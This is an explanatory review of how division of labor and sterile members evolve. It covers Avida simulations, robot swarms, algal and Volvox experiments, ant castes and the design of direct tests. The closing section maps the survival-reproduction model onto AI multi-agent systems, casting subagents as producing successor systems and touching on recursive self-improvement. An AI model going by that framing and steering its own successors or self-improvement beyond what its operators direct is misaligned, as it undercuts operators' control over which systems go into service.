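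### How the first specialists could have coordinated

Cooper and colleagues argue that the need for coordination makes sparse networks a less likely explanation for the first specialists. A signal that assigns roles has little use in a group without roles, so it would have to evolve together with specialization or already exist for another reason. Accelerating returns don't have to evolve in this way because they can follow from physics or chemistry, as when two processes interfere with each other.

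Cells in a cyanobacterial filament exchange signals that determine which of them become nitrogen-fixing heterocysts, so specialists in modern filaments are well coordinated. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider accelerating returns the more likely original cause of specialization, because photosynthesis interferes with nitrogen fixation. Signaling could have evolved later to improve the division of labor.

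Peter Yunker, who reviewed the paper and co-authored the network model, objected that the paper assumed this order of events. The reviewers also noted that perfect and completely random patterns are two extremes. Single cells already respond to their surroundings and to each other, and simple rules can produce alternating patterns with some errors. The reviewers asked how accurate a pattern would have to be.

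For an even ring with linear returns, the formula for ΔW shows that specialists do better than generalists if the fraction of links that join a helper to a reproducer exceeds 1/(2λ). Suppose the cells are meant to alternate roles, but each takes the wrong one with a fixed probability. At λ = 2/3, specialists still do better if that probability is below about 15%. If returns diminish slightly for both jobs (α = 0.9), the limit for complete specialists is about 7%. If helpers give everything away and returns are linear, any pattern better than chance is enough. So a crude coordination mechanism could suffice, but only where returns are close to linear or helpers give away a very large share of what they produce.

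In response to the reviewers, Cooper and colleagues accepted that imperfect coordination might be enough. A cell could respond to the number of its neighbors or to the local concentration of some resource, which would reduce fitness less than a dedicated signal would. They maintained that anyone proposing such a cue should justify it for the species in question and include its effect on fitness in the model. That is reasonable, but as the reviewers pointed out, accelerating returns need evidence too. Reconstructing the ancestors of living species might show whether coordination or specialization came first.

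Age is one cue that animals have before they divide any labor. According to *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution*, termites that live inside the wood they eat typically do all the colony's tasks in turn as they age, starting with work as larvae and ending with reproduction. *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* models helpers that divide tasks other than reproduction. An assessment published with that paper concludes that distinct helper roles evolve most reliably in the model when helpers can evolve to switch tasks with age and dominance also plays a part.

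But coordination alone does not make specialization worthwhile. In response-threshold models, each worker begins a task when the need for it passes that worker's threshold, so differences in thresholds can sort workers into roles. *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model* (2023) reports that earlier attempts to evolve a division of tasks this way produced specialists only when the modelers added a penalty for switching tasks. Such a penalty creates accelerating returns.

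These requirements may help explain why specialization is far from universal. Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner found the conditions for it surprisingly restrictive. Simpson observes in *The evolutionary history of division of labour* (2012) that many colonial and social animals have no division of labor after up to 500 million years of evolution. He argues that theories in which differences between members arise easily cannot explain this absence.

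## Simulated evolution of specialists

In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) tested how a penalty for switching tasks affects self-copying computer programs that live in groups. The penalty is like the one in the response-threshold models. Any program that divides tasks has to arise by mutation and spread through selection among groups, because no equation gives the programs their best division of effort.

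### A cost for switching tasks

The experiments ran on Avida, software in which each organism is a circular list of instructions with its own simulated processor. Mutations replace one instruction with another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* explains that any sequence of instructions is a valid program, although it may do nothing useful.

*The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011), the dissertation behind the 2012 paper, describes the design. A group starts as a single organism that makes copies of itself. Its members earn resources for the group by computing nine logical functions, such as NOT and AND. Once the group has collected 500 units, it founds a new group, which replaces an existing one.

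Each of the nine tasks has its own pool of resources, which starts with 100 units. Each performance of a task takes up to 5% of what is left in its pool, so a group that repeats one task soon gains little from it. Groups do better with a variety of tasks, whether each member performs them all or keeps to one. Depending on the treatment, an organism lost 0, 25 or 50 processor cycles each time it changed tasks, and any such loss favors groups whose members each keep to one task. Goldsby ran 50 populations per treatment, each for about 200,000 updates, Avida's unit of time.

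This penalty makes returns accelerate. Suppose an organism has 600 cycles, each task takes 25 and each switch takes another 25. A specialist performs its task 24 times. An organism that alternates between two tasks performs each six times, half the average for two opposite specialists. If it switches only once, it performs 23 tasks in total. The trade-off between tasks is therefore convex, but its depth depends on how often a generalist switches. Goldsby set the penalty but did not measure the resulting curve.

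Goldsby measured division of labor with mutual information, which is how much knowing an organism's identity helps predict the task it performs. The score is zero if all members perform the same mix of tasks, and its maximum rises with the number of tasks. The table gives the average scores at the end of the runs. In a "role" task, an organism only has to set an identification number to a particular value.

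| Tasks available | Units needed to found a group | No cost | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 logic tasks | 250 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 9 logic tasks | 500 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 9 logic tasks | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 9 logic tasks and 6 roles | 1,000 | 1.39 | 1.66 | 1.72 |
| 25 roles | 1,000 | 1.85 | 2.50 | 2.61 |

In the main experiment, with nine logic tasks and a requirement of 500 units, the score more than doubled between the lowest and highest cost. Groups performed five or six kinds of task in every treatment, so the increase came from greater specialization among members, not from a greater variety of tasks.

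Switching costs mattered less when groups needed 1,000 units for the same nine tasks. The pools started with only 900 units, so groups had to wait for more to flow in and gained from working on all the tasks at once. Goldsby found that this favored some division of labor even without a switching cost. The 50-cycle cost still raised the score, but the increase was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the 25-cycle cost did not raise it significantly.

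Other simulations without switching costs produced little lasting specialization. In *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, simulated colonies did best when they divided their work between two tasks in a 3:1 ratio. They evolved that ratio, but in 19 of 20 simulations the workers switched tasks more often than chance would predict. A colony can reach the right ratio without specialists if every worker divides its time in that ratio. Meyer (2018), in *Evolving Specialization in an Agent-Based Model Without Task-Switching Costs*, found only temporary specialization.

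Goldsby changed the switching cost and held the other rules constant, so the experiment shows that such a cost is enough to increase specialization in Avida. Avida runs cannot determine whether real cells or insects face a comparable cost.

### Coordination and dependence

The organisms could sense their position and send messages to their neighbors. To find out which ability they used to coordinate, Goldsby replaced the relevant instructions in successful groups with inactive ones. In the 25-role environment, removing position sensing cut the median score from 2.39 to 0, while removing messages did no harm. With the nine logic tasks, the reverse was true. Many of the disabled groups could not collect enough resources to reproduce at all.

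One group in the 25-role environment evolved a short rule for assigning roles. Each organism multiplied its row number by five and added its column number, so an organism in column 3 of row 2 took role 13. On a five-by-five grid, this gives every position a different role. Cooper and colleagues had argued that the first specialists would have lacked this kind of coordination. The Avida experiments do not settle whether they did, because the experimenters supplied the instructions for sensing and messaging from the start.

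Specialization also made members dependent on each other. Goldsby and colleagues report that under high switching costs, members of many groups could no longer perform tasks in isolation. In a university news release, *Division of labor offers insight into the evolution of multicellular life* (2012), Charles Ofria, one of the researchers, said that isolated organisms could no longer copy themselves either.

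Goldsby traced one group step by step, showing how such dependence can arise. Its members sent each other the results of simple tasks and used them to perform harder ones. Early in the group's life, for example, an offspring computed NOT and sent the answer to its parent, which used it to compute two more complex functions. When Goldsby gave each organism different input numbers, so that its neighbors' answers were useless to it, the group could not perform any tasks.

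The groups divided labor by task, even though isolated members lost the ability to copy themselves. Avida kept a separate copy of each group's genome and used it to found new groups. The working members copied themselves only within their group, so the experiment built in the separation between germ and soma and could not test how it evolves. Goldsby proposed adding a penalty for switching between work and reproduction, modeled on the flagella of *Volvox*.

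### Dangerous work

Another of Goldsby's experiments made one task dangerous instead of penalizing switches between tasks. Groups had to perform two tasks 250 times each, and one killed the organism performing it a quarter of the time. The ancestor performed the dangerous task first, but its descendants evolved to postpone it to an average age of about 750 cycles, compared with about 453 for the safe task. In one group, members twice performed the safe task and copied themselves, then repeated the dangerous task until it killed them.

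Here every member reproduces before risking its life, so none has to be sterile. Delaying the harmful work helps less if that work damages the genome and the group chooses the next group's founder only afterward.

Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues studied that situation in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (2014). Michod and Bendich's hypothesis starts from the fact that the reactions that supply a cell with energy also produce molecules that damage DNA. An organism could protect its genome by keeping some cells inactive while others do this "dirty work."

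The simulated world contained 400 groups of up to 25 cells. As before, cells collected resources by computing logical functions, and a group reproduced when it had 500 units. This time, a randomly chosen cell from the old group founded the new one. NOT was harmless, but after a cell performed any of the other eight functions, each instruction in its genome had a fixed probability of mutating. A cell could also run an instruction that made it and its descendants permanently sterile, meaning that they could divide within their group but could not found new ones.

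Goldsby and colleagues ran 30 populations at each of six levels of damage. The second column of the table gives each level as the chance that one performance causes at least one mutation in a genome of 100 instructions.

| Mutation probability per instruction | Chance of a mutation per performance | Sterile cells that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Few |
| 0.0000075 | 0.07% | Few, and they did less damaging work than other cells |
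| 0.000075 | 0.7% | More, and they did 89% of the damaging work |
| 0.00075 | 7% | 72% of cells, and they did 99% of the damaging work |
| 0.0075 | 53% | Fewer again |
| 0.075 | Over 99.9% | Few |

At the most favorable damage level, 0.00075, the average sterile cell performed about 64 damaging functions and the average germ cell 0.6. With less damage, there was little to gain from protecting the germ cells. With much more damage, performing a function just once could ruin a cell, so groups never took up the damaging functions that sterile cells would have specialized in.

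This was a reproductive division of labor, again caused by accelerating returns. The rules Goldsby and colleagues used imply a convex trade-off between work and the chance of keeping an intact genome, although they did not measure the curve. At a level of 0.00075, a genome of 100 instructions has a 47% chance of escaping mutation after ten damaging functions and a 22% chance after 20. Two cells that perform ten each therefore average 47%, compared with 61% if one performs all 20 and the other none.

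The rules also explain the high proportion of sterile cells. The basic model favors an even split because every germ cell adds fecundity. In these groups, each new group needs only one founder. Additional germ cells do not increase the number of founders, so most cells can work.

### How sterile cells evolved

The simulations also showed the steps by which groups reached this arrangement, which an optimization model leaves out. In all 30 populations at the most favorable damage level, cells first divided the damaging work unequally while all of them could still found new groups. The cells that did more of the work became sterile only later. The unequal division sped up the group's reproduction and spared some genomes from damage, and sterility then ensured that founders came from the spared cells.

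Goldsby and colleagues tested whether the first step was necessary by spreading the damage evenly. Whenever a cell that could found new groups performed a damaging function, the software applied the mutations to the least damaged of the cells with that ability. Dividing the work unequally no longer protected any genome, and the proportion of sterile cells fell from 72% to 6%.

Coordination came before sterility in these lineages because the cells needed some way to divide the work unequally. Removing the instruction for receiving messages made the final groups less efficient in 29 of the 30 populations, and removing the instruction for sensing position did so in 12. As in the earlier experiments, the cells had access to both instructions from the start.

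Selection within groups could have undermined this specialization, since a working cell that regains the ability to found groups has an advantage over its sterile neighbors. The researchers restored this ability in some working cells by deleting their sterility instruction. These cells spread at first but eventually died out because the groups they founded carried more damage.

Sterile cells also let groups perform more damaging functions. In another experiment, where some functions did far more damage than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved sterile cells, and 24 of those 27 came to perform the most damaging function. Only three of 30 populations did so when sterility was impossible. However, groups with sterile cells aged faster. In old age, they collected resources at 18% of their youthful rate, compared with 40% for groups that could not evolve sterile cells.

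Goldsby and colleagues conclude that the conflict between doing work and keeping the genome intact is sufficient for a reproductive division of labor to evolve, but is not the only possible cause. The conclusion also depends on groups needing to do the damaging work. When the harmless function NOT drew on an unlimited resource, groups evolved neither damaging functions nor sterile cells. The rate of damage was an input to the simulations, so it remains an open question whether ordinary metabolism in living organisms damages DNA at a rate in the favorable range.

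These experiments started with cells already in groups. In the follow-up by Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023), *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, groups had to evolve from single cells. This happened when mutations caused a cell's offspring to stay with it instead of leaving to found a new organism (*AvidaMT*, the software's documentation). Conlin and colleagues found that groups often evolved a reproductive division of labor, which made them less likely to return to single-celled life.

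Genome damage can also create helpers. *Evolution of genome fragility enables microbial division of labor* describes simulated bacterial colonies in which cells with few growth genes made antibiotics but rarely divided. These cells could not sustain a lineage, so fast-growing cells produced new ones in each growth cycle. Early in the simulation, 61% of the bacteria made 99% of the antibiotics, but later only 14% did. The helpers were scattered irregularly through the colony, whereas roles on the Avida grid formed a regular pattern.

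### Robots on a slope

The Avida experimenters imposed the penalty for switching tasks directly, but in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) let it arise from the terrain. They took the idea from leafcutter ants, some of which cut leaves in a tree and drop them for others to carry home.

Teams of four simulated robots had to bring objects from a source at the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. The robots moved at 0.15 meters per second on flat ground but at most 0.015 uphill. Objects dropped on the slope slid down at 1 meter per second and piled up at its foot. A generalist had to climb the slope for every object it fetched from the source. A "dropper" could climb once and stay at the top, pushing objects down, while a "collector" carried them from the pile to the nest.

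Ferrante and colleagues first programmed these three strategies by hand and tested every possible mix in a team of four. On the slope, two droppers and two collectors did best, bringing home about 144 objects in 5,000 seconds. On flat ground, four generalists did best, with about 120. A team of only droppers or only collectors would deliver nothing.

These tests measured the performance of whole teams, not an individual robot's trade-off curve. Robots that stay in one place avoid repeated climbing, which implies accelerating returns for them. But the slope also moved objects faster than any robot could, and Ferrante and colleagues credit both effects. The two arenas differed in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

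The researchers then let the robots' behavior evolve from simple components: moving toward or away from a light, wandering at random, and picking up or dropping an object. All four robots in a team had the same program, and selection depended only on how many objects the team brought home. The software copied successful programs and the robots did not reproduce, so the split that evolved was among tasks.

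In 13 of 22 runs, most objects ended up being handled by more than one robot. The best evolved team brought home about 135 objects, not significantly fewer than the best hand-programmed team. Once a high level of specialization evolved, it never disappeared. Some of the other runs got stuck with generalists, although specialists would have done better, and others got stuck with robots that moved poorly. On flat ground, no run evolved this division of tasks.

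The evolved robots could switch roles. They moved between the source and the pile partly at random, and a robot heading uphill turned back with an object if it found one in the pile. Robots therefore tended to collect when the pile was full and continue to the source when it was empty. In a typical run, two robots were dropping objects and two were collecting them after 500 to 1,000 seconds, without exchanging any messages.

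## Measurements and comparisons in living organisms

The designers of these simulations chose the switching costs, damage rates and slopes that made specialization pay. In living organisms, biologists have to measure the shape of the trade-off, and in 2006 Michod and colleagues still could not point to a study that had done so in detail.

In 2021, Bernardes, John and colleagues aimed to fill this gap with the experiment reported in *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity*.

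### Ten algal lines and a predator

Bernardes and colleagues split each of ten strains of the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* between two flasks and added a few rotifers to one flask of each pair. Rotifers are microscopic animals that filter algae from the water and eat large clumps less often than single cells. For six months, the researchers replaced about half of each culture with fresh medium every seven to ten days. They then isolated clones from every flask and grew them under identical conditions for at least 20 generations before testing them, so that any remaining differences were likely to be heritable.

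Algal cells stuck together in groups in 49 of 97 clones from flasks with predatory rotifers, compared with 15 of 112 from flasks without them. Groups appeared in all ten strains with rotifers and in four without them. Rotifer populations grew more slowly when they fed on groups than when they fed on single cells, so grouping protected the algae. But groups reproduced more slowly than single cells, and fewer of them could swim.

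The paper's figure of about 500 generations assumes that the algae doubled every 0.4 days throughout, as they would under ideal conditions. The true number may be much smaller. Replacing half of a full culture leaves room for only one doubling, and six months allowed about 18 to 26 replacements. Any further generations must have made up for cells that died or that rotifers ate.

To find the shape of the trade-off, Bernardes and colleagues fitted the same function to groups and to single cells:

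y = a × x^κ

Here y is the growth rate of the algae, x is the growth rate of rotifers feeding on them, a is a constant and κ is the shape parameter. The researchers classified a curve as convex if κ was negative and concave if κ was positive.

| Clones | All flasks | Flasks with rotifers | Flasks without rotifers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell groups | −0.56 ± 0.24 | −0.52 ± 0.28 | Too few to fit |
| Single cells | −0.34 ± 0.10 | No significant curve | −0.47 ± 0.12 |

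They concluded that both trade-offs were convex, and that the one for groups was stronger.

### What the fitted curve could detect

This function cannot describe a concave trade-off. For positive a and x, its slope is aκx^(κ − 1) and its second derivative is aκ(κ − 1)x^(κ − 2). If κ is negative, the curve falls and is convex. If κ is positive, the curve rises, so there is no trade-off.

Suppose four clones have survival scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and reproduction scores of 0.96, 0.84, 0.64 and 0.36. These points lie on the concave curve y = 1 − x². The best-fitting power function, by least squares, has a κ of about −0.5, close to the value for cell groups. The researchers' rule would therefore classify this concave trade-off as convex. A quadratic function could have distinguished the two shapes, because it can bend either way.

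The direction of the relationship is also unclear. A low rotifer growth rate means the algae are well defended, and the methods describe no step that reverses this scale. Taken literally, a negative κ would mean that the best-defended clones also reproduced fastest, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Elsewhere, the paper puts survival on the vertical axis, where the formula has algal growth. The researchers may have reversed or swapped the axes without saying so, but even then the function could not have produced a concave trade-off.

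According to the methods, the researchers tested algal growth by measuring the density of algae kept with a fixed population of rotifers. If so, the measured growth rate already includes losses to the predator. Poorly defended clones would seem to reproduce slowly because rotifers were eating them, and this alone could make algal growth fall as rotifer growth rises.

Even if one accepts the classification, the convex trade-off found for single-celled clones contradicts Michod and colleagues' prediction that single cells have a concave one. The claim that groups have a more convex trade-off than single cells is also weak, because their ranges overlap. Single cells in the flasks without rotifers had a κ of −0.47, close to the −0.52 for groups in the flasks with rotifers.

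The comparison among clones raises a separate problem. In the theory, the trade-off curve shows what one cell could achieve by dividing its effort differently, but clones can also differ in many other ways, including general vigor. A clone with a better metabolism may both survive and reproduce better than another, even though both face the same kind of trade-off. A curve through the middle of the data for a set of clones therefore need not have the same shape as the limit on any one cell.

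Survival in this experiment also depended on whether cells stuck together, since rotifers have trouble eating large clumps. This trade-off differs from the one between swimming and dividing in a *Volvox* cell. It may explain why groups evolved, but not why some of their members would become sterile.

No division into germ and soma evolved. Some clones contained both groups and single cells, and Bernardes and colleagues suggest that the single cells might have been a stage in the groups' life cycle or parts of the groups. They did not design the experiment to test whether such a mixture was fitter than either form alone. Their genetic analysis offers clearer evidence that the groups were heritable. Nine clones that grew in groups shared 181 genetic variants, several in a gene for proteins of the matrix that holds cells together, while nine single-celled clones shared only 83. However, all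 nine group clones came from flasks with rotifers and all nine single-celled clones from flasks without them, so some of the variants may reflect life with a predator rather than group formation.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that predation favors groups and that the protection groups gain comes with slower growth. It does not establish the curvature of that trade-off.

### Swimming force in mutant colonies

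The mutants of *Volvox carteri* match the theory's trade-off more closely, because they change how individual cells divide their effort. In the *regA* mutant, normally sterile cells also reproduce, and a swimming cell exerts on average about half the normal force. In the double mutant, every cell both swims and reproduces, and the average force falls to about a quarter of normal.

Solari, Kessler and Michod (2006), in *A Hydrodynamics Approach to the Evolution of Multicellularity*, explain how they measured this force. They filmed colonies swimming upward in the dark under infrared light, which the algae cannot detect. They then removed the flagella with a mild acid and filmed the same kinds of colony sinking. A colony swimming upward at a steady speed has to overcome both its weight in water and the drag on its surface. The sinking speed reveals the weight, so the total swimming force is

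F = 6πηR × (V_up + V_sed)

where η is the viscosity of water, R is the colony's radius, and V_up and V_sed are its upward and sinking speeds. Dividing F by the number of cells with flagella gives the force per cell.

The mutant colonies are much smaller than normal ones, which could have affected the comparison. A normal colony in these experiments had about 2,200 cells, a *regA* colony about 240 and a double-mutant colony about 560. Across species, Solari and colleagues found that force per cell declines with colony size, in proportion to N^(−0.21). If the mutants followed the same relationship, *regA* cells should have exerted about 60% more force than normal cells, and double-mutant cells about 30% more. Smaller colony size therefore does not explain the decline measured in the mutants.

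A point on the trade-off curve needs both a viability and a fecundity, and force per cell gives only the viability. If a normal sterile cell has a viability of 1, a double-mutant cell has a viability of about 0.25. If a normal germ cell has a fecundity of 1, the mutant cell lies below the chord between the two specialists only if its fecundity is less than about 0.75.

Whether a double mutant lies above or below the chord depends on how one counts offspring. If each of its cells forms one daughter colony, as a normal germ cell does, the mutant's fecundity is 1 and its point lies well above the chord. But the daughter colony has only about a quarter as many cells as a normal one. If one counts cells instead of colonies, the mutant's fecundity is about 0.25 and its point lies well below the chord, at the same point as an even split of effort on the convex curve with α = 2.

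Neither count is obviously correct, because a small daughter colony contributes something to fitness but may survive less well than a large one. If the initial cost of reproduction rises with colony size, as the theory holds, cells that make 560-cell daughters would also have a different trade-off curve from cells that make 2,200-cell daughters, so the mutant would not lie on the normal curve.

The force measurements also cast doubt on the assumption that viability adds up across cells. If force per cell falls in proportion to N^(−0.21), a colony with twice as many cells has only about 1.73 times the total force, and each cell in a 2,000-cell colony contributes about a fifth of what it would alone. The pair argument still holds if the colony's viability depends only on the total of its cells' efforts. But a test that measured single cells and added up the results would overestimate how well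 a large colony swims.

### Colony size and sterile cells

If a larger colony imposes a higher cost on cells that reproduce, larger species should have more sterile cells per reproductive cell. Solari and colleagues counted both kinds in laboratory cultures. The table gives averages and lists *Volvox carteri* twice because they grew it under two light levels.

| Species | Cells per colony | Reproductive cells | Sterile cells per reproductive cell |
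|---|---|---|---|
| *Gonium pectorale* | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| *Eudorina elegans* | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| *Pleodorina californica* | 95 | 55 | 0.77 |
| *Volvox obversus* | 891 | 8 | 106 |
| *Volvox tertius* | 1,138 | 13 | 88 |
| *Volvox carteri*, dimmer light | 1,218 | 9 | 140 |
| *Volvox aureus* | 1,635 | 5 | 338 |
| *Volvox carteri*, brighter light | 2,202 | 12 | 185 |
| *Volvox rousseletii* | 3,078 | 13 | 243 |

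The ratio rises overall, but mostly through a single large jump between *Pleodorina* and *Volvox*. The order is less regular among the *Volvox* species, where *Volvox aureus* has the highest ratio although *Volvox rousseletii* has nearly twice as many cells. The species are also related, so they are not all independent evidence. But *Volvox* colonies with separate germ and soma evolved several times from different ancestors, so shared descent alone is less likely to explain the pattern.

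Solari and colleagues calculate when the weight of growing reproductive cells makes a colony sink. They start with an undifferentiated colony of N *Chlamydomonas*-like cells, each of which must grow about N-fold before it can produce a new colony of the same size. Their values for swimming force, cell size and density imply that one cell's flagella can hold up about 29 times the cell's own weight in water. The colony can therefore stay afloat with fully grown reproductive cells only if it has fewer than about 29 cells.

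A larger colony needs sterile cells, which stay small and have lifting power to spare. Suppose it has R reproductive cells, which keep their flagella, and N − R sterile ones. Measured in units of one small cell's weight, the colony weighs R × N + (N − R), and its flagella can lift 29 × N. Setting these equal gives

R = 28N / (N − 1)

which is close to 28 for any large colony. As colonies grow, each reproductive cell becomes heavier in proportion to N, while the number of flagella also rises in proportion to N. The number of reproductive cells that the colony can carry therefore stays almost constant, and all the additional cells have to be sterile. The required share of sterile cells is 56% in a colony of 64 cells and almost 99% in one of 2,048.

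This rough calculation reproduces the main pattern in the table better than the basic model's even split between soma and germ, but it is less accurate for individual species. *Pleodorina* has about twice as many reproductive cells as the calculation allows, and *Volvox* has fewer. Including the decline in force per cell reduces the limit to about five reproductive cells in a 2,000-cell colony. *Volvox carteri* exceeds that limit, and Solari and colleagues found that its colonies stop swimming and sink once the daughters have formed inside them. Sinking may be less dangerous than it seems, because most daughters kept in the dark for five hours hatched early.

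The calculation depends on the weight of the embryos and the requirement that the colony stay afloat, not on the curvature of a cell's trade-off. That requirement makes the benefit of swimming accelerate, since a colony gains little from its flagella until they can lift it. The ratios are thus consistent with a large initial cost of reproduction, but they do not show whether each cell's trade-off is convex.

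They also don't show whether larger colonies led to sterile cells or sterile cells allowed colonies to become larger. The double mutant's colonies, which have about 560 cells and no permanent soma, are larger than those of any known living species without sterile cells, but they become too heavy to swim as their embryos grow. Large colonies therefore seem to need sterile cells to stay afloat, even if selection for size came first.

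Other explanations of soma can account for the same ratios. In *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos argue that sterile cells also limit which mutations can reach the next generation. A large body requires more cell divisions, so more mutations can arise, which could strengthen selection for a small, protected germ line. They cite evidence that the spore-forming lineages of some fungi mutate more slowly than the surrounding tissue. This difference could have favored sterile cells in the first place, or it could have evolved after germ and soma separated.

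### Sterile workers in ant colonies

Ants allow a larger comparison because their workers range from nearly full reproductive ability to complete sterility. In *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 546 species and sorted workers into four categories: full ability to produce sons and daughters, reduced ability to do so, ability to produce only sons, and complete sterility. The third category exists because unfertilized ant eggs develop into males, so a worker that cannot mate may still have sons.

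Only 42% of the species had completely sterile workers. Turner and colleagues mapped the categories onto evolutionary trees and estimated that complete sterility had evolved about 17 separate times, generally in lineages that passed through the categories in order. Larger colonies favored both sterile workers and a greater difference in size between queens and workers. In some species, a queen is more than 300 times as large as a worker.

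Larger colonies might favor sterile workers, but smaller or more specialized workers might also allow a colony to grow, so a correlation between colony size and sterility doesn't show which caused the other. Turner and colleagues therefore compared several causal models and estimated the order in which the traits changed. Their results support the view that colony size drove the division of labor. This conclusion still depends on reconstructed history, and for some species the researchers inferred the workers' category from close relatives.

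The same researchers report in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues, 2024) that bigger colonies also evolved more kinds of worker, and so a greater division of tasks.

These findings fit the prediction that large groups favor specialists, but one explanation applies to ants and not to *Volvox* cells. A worker ant that keeps its ovaries might replace the queen if she dies. If all workers are equally likely to succeed her, each has a one in ten chance in a colony of ten workers and a one in 10,000 chance in a colony of 10,000. Keeping the ability to reproduce therefore becomes less valuable as colonies grow, even if the trade-off between working and reproducing keeps the same shape.

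Workers in an ant colony are usually relatives, not clones, so they can compete over who reproduces. Queens and other workers may stop a worker from breeding even when it is physically able to. The proof's assumption that selection acts only between groups therefore fits ants less well than algae.

According to Turner and colleagues, the ancestral ant worker probably had full reproductive potential but was effectively sterile when a queen was present. If so, a social cue coordinated roles before workers lost the physical ability to reproduce. In the models of Cooper and colleagues, an existing cue of this kind could allow specialists to evolve without accelerating returns. The presence of such a cue does not show whether returns were accelerating in ants.

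### Queens that live long and lay many eggs

In most animals, individuals that reproduce more tend to die sooner, but social insects appear to be an exception. The queens of some species live for decades, while their workers often live for only a few months (Bernadou, Kramer and Korb, 2021, *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Social Insects, the Importance of Worker Sterility*). Queens of the fungus-growing termite *Macrotermes* can live for more than 20 years and lay 20,000 eggs a day, a rate that would produce about 146 million eggs in 20 years.

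Viability in the basic model is a member's contribution to the survival of the group, not its own lifespan. A queen that neither gathers food nor defends the nest may contribute little viability, however long she lives, while her workers contribute a great deal during their short lives. Queens and workers can therefore be specialists at opposite ends of a trade-off. If viability were measured by lifespan instead, a long-lived, fertile queen would be near the top right corner of the trade-off graph, far outside any curve that also described her workers.

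The queen's long life nevertheless conflicts with other parts of the model. The proof gives every member the same curve, which doesn't depend on what the others do. But a queen's options depend on the workers who feed and protect her. With more food, she can both live longer and lay more eggs. Comparing a well-fed queen with a poorly fed worker would then show survival and reproduction rising together, even though each animal might face a trade-off between the two.

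Bernadou and colleagues see this escape from the usual trade-off as a benefit of the division of labor, and suggest that it helps drive the evolution of highly integrated colonies. One possible mechanism is gene duplication. If a single gene affects both fertility and lifespan, selection may be unable to improve one without harming the other, but a second copy can take on a different function in queens than in workers. In that case, specialization changes the trade-off, and we cannot infer from measurements on modern queens what shape it had when workers first gave up reproduction.

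The formula W = V × B also fits colonies with long-lived queens poorly, because it assumes that a parent group reproduces once and then dies. Measuring the fitness of a colony that produces new queens year after year requires adding up its reproduction over many seasons. Survival is then worth more, because a colony that survives one season can reproduce again in the next.

### Designs for a direct test

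Cooper and colleagues propose experiments that would change how specialized the members of a group are and measure the effect on the group's fitness. They suggest using microbes, because researchers can grow helpers and reproducers together and alter each type genetically. Researchers would first have to show that the species divides its labor and that helping reduces reproduction.

To look for accelerating returns, an experimenter would vary how much the helpers help, using at least three levels, while leaving the reproducers unchanged. A separate set of at least three treatments would vary how much the reproducers reproduce. Two levels are not enough because a straight line passes through any two points. With three equally spaced levels, returns are accelerating if the second increase in output is larger than the first. If a helper's output is the square of its effort (α = 2), raising effort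 from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.31 and going from 0.75 to 1 adds 0.44. If its output is the square root of its effort (α = 0.5), the same steps add 0.16 and then 0.13.

The choice of effort levels matters as much as their number. Suppose α = 1.2, so returns accelerate only slightly, and measurements have a standard deviation of 5% of a full helper's output. With effort levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the difference between the two successive increases in output is 0.019, and about 160 replicates of each treatment would be needed to make that difference twice its standard error. With levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, the difference is 0.129, and four replicates of each treatment would be enough.

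An initial cost of reproduction makes it especially important to include members that do not reproduce at all. If a cell produces no offspring until it puts a fifth of its effort into reproduction, efforts of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give fecundities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These lie on a straight line, so the experimenter would find no acceleration. Efforts of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 give fecundities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, which show the acceleration.

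The other two routes to specialization require different comparisons. If members differ from the start, raising the helpers' contribution should change group fitness by a different amount than raising the reproducers' contribution. For reciprocal specialization, Cooper and colleagues recommend a factorial experiment, which combines every level of helping with every level of reproduction. The effect of changing one type should then depend on the level of the other, and at least one combination should be fitter than a group of generalists. The interaction alone would be weak evidence, because when group fitness is the product of survival and reproduction, more helping always raises fitness more in a group that reproduces more, even if generalists are best.

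By these standards, the rotifer experiment did not test accelerating returns in the division of labor, because the researchers compared evolved clones and did not set how specialized the members were. The *Volvox carteri* strains are closer to a graded series, from normal colonies through *regA* mutants to double mutants. To use them as a test, experimenters would have to measure how many daughter colonies survive from each strain, as well as how hard its cells swim, and separate the effect of specialization from that of colony size, which varies about ninefold among the three strains.

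## What survival and reproduction would mean for AI subagents

The algebra of the proof applies to any group, biological or not, whose members divide their effort between keeping the group going and producing new groups. A multi-agent system might be such a group. In these systems, several running instances of AI models, usually language models, work together on a larger job. Each instance is a subagent with its own instructions and its own working memory, the text it can take into account at one time.

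### Translating the terms

| Term in the model | In an algal colony | In a multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Colony | A system that operators keep, copy or replace as a whole |
| Member | Cell | Subagent |
| Viability | Swimming | Work that keeps the system in service, such as repairing faults |
| Fecundity | Growing and dividing into a new colony | Work that produces a successor system, such as writing its code, training data or instructions |
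| Sterile member | Small cell with flagella | Subagent that does only service work |
| Offspring group | Daughter colony | Successor system that goes into service |

Fecundity needs a strict definition, because almost any useful work might help a later version somehow. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves and then use the improved version to continue), offers a usable test, which is whether the next round inherits the change. An agent that rewrites its own tools and keeps them passes this test, but a model that answers better because it uses more computing time on one question does not.

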